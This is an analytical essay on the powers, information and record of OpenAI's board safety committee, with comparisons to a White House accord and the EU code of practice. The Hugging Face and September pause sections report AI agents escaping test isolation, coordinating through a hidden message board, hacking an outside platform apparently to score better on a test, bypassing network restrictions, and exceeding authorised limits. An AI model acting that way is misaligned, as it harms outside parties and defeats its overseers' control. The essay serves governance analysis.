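Even directors whose seats are secure cannot stop a dangerous release if nobody tells them about it in time. OpenAI's old board complained that it was not kept informed, and better-qualified directors might have had the same trouble. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a safety committee of the board now does most of this oversight. Its members can use their knowledge and experience only if the company gives the committee the information and authority it needs.

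The safety committee needs reports that don't pass through the chief executive, who may have the most reason to soften them. It also needs its own staff or advisers, because part-time directors cannot check a long technical report without help. Its members need enough time to read the evidence, and they need to hear about a planned launch while the decision is still open. If they first hear about a model the day before its launch, they will be weighing the danger against signed contracts and a finished marketing campaign. The committee also needs written authority to stop a launch, so that nobody can dispute its power to do so during a crisis.

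Board committees in other industries already have this kind of information and authority. US regulators require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. US law lets the audit committee of a listed company hire the outside auditor and its own lawyers at the company's expense. Congress gave audit committees these powers in 2002, after Enron's directors relied on managers and a friendly auditor.

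### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Six of its nine original members, including Sam Altman, worked for OpenAI and were reviewing their own company's safety decisions. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards, and the company had already begun training its next frontier model.

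The review led OpenAI to reform the committee. In September 2024 Altman left and Zico Kolter became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee, which had previously made recommendations, would now supervise safety evaluations and be able to delay launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) was worded more modestly, saying that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman, and that company leadership would brief it on the test results. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the authority to delay a release as the committee's own.

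OpenAI made a firmer commitment in October 2025, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which allowed the company's reorganisation to go ahead. The board's safety committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

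These powers are not fully secure. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require his consent. Since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, people whose decisions the committee reviews could vote to weaken it. The attorney general could object that the memorandum also entitles the committee to the powers it received in September 2024, and a San Francisco court would have to settle the dispute.

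### Does the power cover training and internal use?

The memorandum is clearest about releases, but much of the danger now arises before release. An AI agent can break into someone else's computers during testing. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and researchers can use one to build a more dangerous model.

Under a separate clause, the committee oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development would ordinarily include training and most internal testing. Under the same clause, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security. Read broadly, this right would let the committee refuse to approve a training run.

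A lawyer for management could read the text more narrowly. The approval right has to be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the reorganisation, and the power OpenAI had publicly described was to delay releases. The phrase "up to and including" might also mean that halting a release is the strongest step the committee can take. The broad reading seems better, because it would be odd to make a committee responsible for development without letting it stop any development work. But the question should be settled before an AI agent escapes the company's control. The contract containing the approval right would probably settle it. OpenAI had to give that contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

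OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, its highest category of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. Company leadership approves or rejects the proposed safeguards, and the board's safety committee only oversees those decisions. This arrangement can work for a release, because the committee may have time to intervene before customers get the model. But if leadership approves a training run with inadequate safeguards, the model may escape before the committee meets.

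### The committee's information, staff and record

Kolter and Paul Christiano are both observers on the Group's board, but the memorandum guarantees this role only for Kolter, as the committee's chair. It also entitles him to the information that the Group's board regularly receives, and to anything else it receives about AI safety and security. This right covers only what managers send to the Group's board, so they would not breach it by keeping a problem from both boards.

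OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee would have regular contact with representatives of the company's safety and security teams. This could give the committee the information it lacks, provided that members can choose which employees they meet and can meet them without executives in the room.

The terms on staff are more generous. The Group must provide, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers at two advocacy groups that have criticised the reorganisation, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The Foundation had hired people to run its charitable grants. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures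 safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

The committee may have staff that OpenAI has never mentioned. If it doesn't, the Foundation's directors are mainly responsible, not the Group, because they make the final decisions on resources. The Foundation's stake in the business was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so half a dozen researchers who answered only to the committee would cost it very little by comparison.

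The best evidence that the committee does real work is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that the committee's requests for more data had delayed others, and that management had not pushed back. In the testimony the lawyers quote, he did not name the models or give the reasons. Two delays could mean the committee is strict or lax, depending on how many unsafe models it saw. Management's cooperation is encouraging, but a short delay to an ordinary launch is much easier to accept than a long halt to the company's most valuable model.

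### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 agents were involved, out of roughly 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

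OpenAI had many chances to prevent this:

- In May, employees noticed agents on separate tasks communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests after patching the server. The attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend.

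According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several warnings. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

The only role OpenAI has publicly described for the committee came after the attack, when it was overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings on new controls over the company's computer systems (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes, which is the most important question about its role. If members knew about the crashed server and let the tests continue, OpenAI needs directors with better judgement. If nobody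 told them, new directors would make little difference without new reporting rules.

The committee had relevant expertise. Kolter studies how to break AI models' safeguards, so he was as likely as almost any director to understand why the message board was alarming. OpenAI also could not have relied on the power to halt releases, because it never meant to release one of the models involved, a research prototype.

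Part of the failure occurred below executive level. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed the activity before anyone connected it with Hugging Face. Either way, the committee could not receive a report until someone had written one. OpenAI could require staff to notify Kolter within a day whenever an agent gets outside its test environment, even if they don't think the escape is serious. He might have heard in May if that rule had been in place.

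### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, and that it had voluntarily told the White House. Management appears to have learned from what happened in July.

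Eleven days later, OpenAI announced further restrictions. It had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training meant to prepare models for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company restarted that run on 28 August, formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, and released the model, with its hacking abilities restricted, on 3 September.

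It is unclear whether the committee ordered these pauses, approved them or was only told about them. If management can start and end a pause by itself, the committee has not shown that it can impose one, although a company that slows down voluntarily is behaving better than one that has to be forced. The decision to restart the largest run deserved at least as much of the committee's attention as the decision to stop it.

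The release is a clearer test, because the committee's power to stop it was not in doubt. Members would have needed to know whether Astra could still help a criminal who got around the restrictions, and whether the model stayed within its permissions when it worked alone. They could not look up the required safeguards in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to update that document before any model reached a Critical level, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company classed Astra as Critical before making the update. OpenAI was therefore choosing safeguards while preparing to sell the model.

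In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve its safety framework. The committee could reasonably have refused to clear Astra until it had a new framework to approve. It may have had good reasons not to refuse, since Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. But the public has not seen the committee's reasons and cannot tell whether it examined the safeguards itself.

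The timing of the papers also matters. Members had nearly four weeks if they followed Astra from the first public warning, but two days if they first received a full assessment when OpenAI classed the model as Critical. Two days is far too little for part-time directors without staff. Christiano joined six days after the release, so this decision can't be used to judge his influence.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

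OpenAI soon had to stop again. The Associated Press reported in late September that the company had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India instead reported that the trigger was an agent in a training run that had bypassed network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI's pause also covered testing and any other use of its most capable models with software tools. This was much closer to the halt that a committee worried about internal use would want.

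On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The halted launch is good evidence that someone at OpenAI was prepared to lose money for safety. It is not publicly known who made the decision, so it can't be confidently credited to Christiano, who had then been on the committee for less than three weeks. Managers also had their own reasons to shelve the model after the Hugging Face attack, two rounds of pauses and a series of embarrassing disclosures.

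OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing secrets. After each major release or pause, it could state whether the committee reviewed the decision beforehand, whether it required changes, and whether management accepted them. The memorandum already requires the Group to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain recommends that this report cover when the committee used its powers and how it learned of the year's security incidents.

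### The White House accord and the EU code

The US government has asked other companies to set up similar committees. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control as controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

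Having an outside evaluator report to the safety committee is a sensible way to inform directors, because it gives them a source of information that managers don't control. OpenAI's outside assessors, such as METR, could do this if their findings go to Kolter's committee before executives negotiate over the wording.

The accord is voluntary, however, and neither Mascellino nor Business Standard mentions any requirement for what committee members know. A company could probably comply by adding AI to the duties of its audit committee, which already consists of independent directors and hears from internal and external auditors. A retired finance chief on that committee would know how to make sure that managers fixed a reported problem, but would have more trouble noticing that the evaluator had tested for the wrong problem. Business Standard adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor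 or choose a testing method, so a company with a lay committee could also pick an undemanding evaluator.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees responsible for safety when they signed the accord. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have since formed one or given the work to an existing committee. Published accounts of the accord mention no deadline and no duty to announce the members. Because OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation's board, it is more independent than the accord requires but has less direct access to the company's day-to-day information.

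The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies can sign it to show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories assign oversight of the most serious risks to a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors how the company manages these risks should not also run research or product development. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

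The code's resource requirement addresses the biggest apparent weakness of OpenAI's committee. The code is less helpful on veto powers, because a committee can oversee a company's risk management without being able to stop a release.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the European code and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. It includes a section on who is responsible for managing risk. The document has more legal force than the accord because SB 53 lets California fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. But Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework, partly because the governance framework applies largely to models that OpenAI has released to outside users. If so, the rules that are easiest to enforce would have done little about the agents that attacked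 Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Which improvement helps most?

Suppose managers are about to release an unsafe model, and the board has a 50 per cent chance of being told about the danger, a 40 per cent chance of understanding it, a 70 per cent chance of objecting and an 80 per cent chance of being obeyed. These numbers are invented, but if the chances multiply, the board stops the release about 11 per cent of the time.

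| | Told | Understands | Objects | Obeyed | Stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Better understanding | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Better information | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45% |

Appointing safety specialists looks slightly more useful here than improving the reports, because the board starts with a lower chance of understanding the danger than of hearing about it. Doing both makes the board four times as likely to succeed, although the board still fails more than half the time.

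The calculation assumes that a company can improve one number without changing the others, which is unlikely. Adding a specialist also raises the chance that the board hears about the danger, and directors who understand a danger are probably more willing to object to it. But managers who expect the committee to block them may tell it less.

Managers who are honest with the board also tend to obey it, which the averages don't show. Suppose that half of all management teams are cooperative. They tell the board about the danger with a probability of 0.9 and always obey its decision. The other half are evasive, and they tell the board with a probability of 0.1 and obey with a probability of 0.6. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.8. If the board is as likely as before to understand the danger and object, it stops 25 per cent of unsafe releases under cooperative managers and less than 2 per cent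 under evasive ones. Evasive managers probably also propose more unsafe releases.

When managers are evasive, raising the board's understanding from 0.4 to 0.9 increases its chance of stopping the release to only about 4 per cent. If letting staff report directly to the committee raised the chance of being told from 0.1 to 0.5, the board's chance of stopping the release would be about 8 per cent, even without the extra expertise. That is still low, but it reverses the order in the table. A company that trusts its managers might reasonably look for a specialist first, while one that doubts them should start with the reporting rules.
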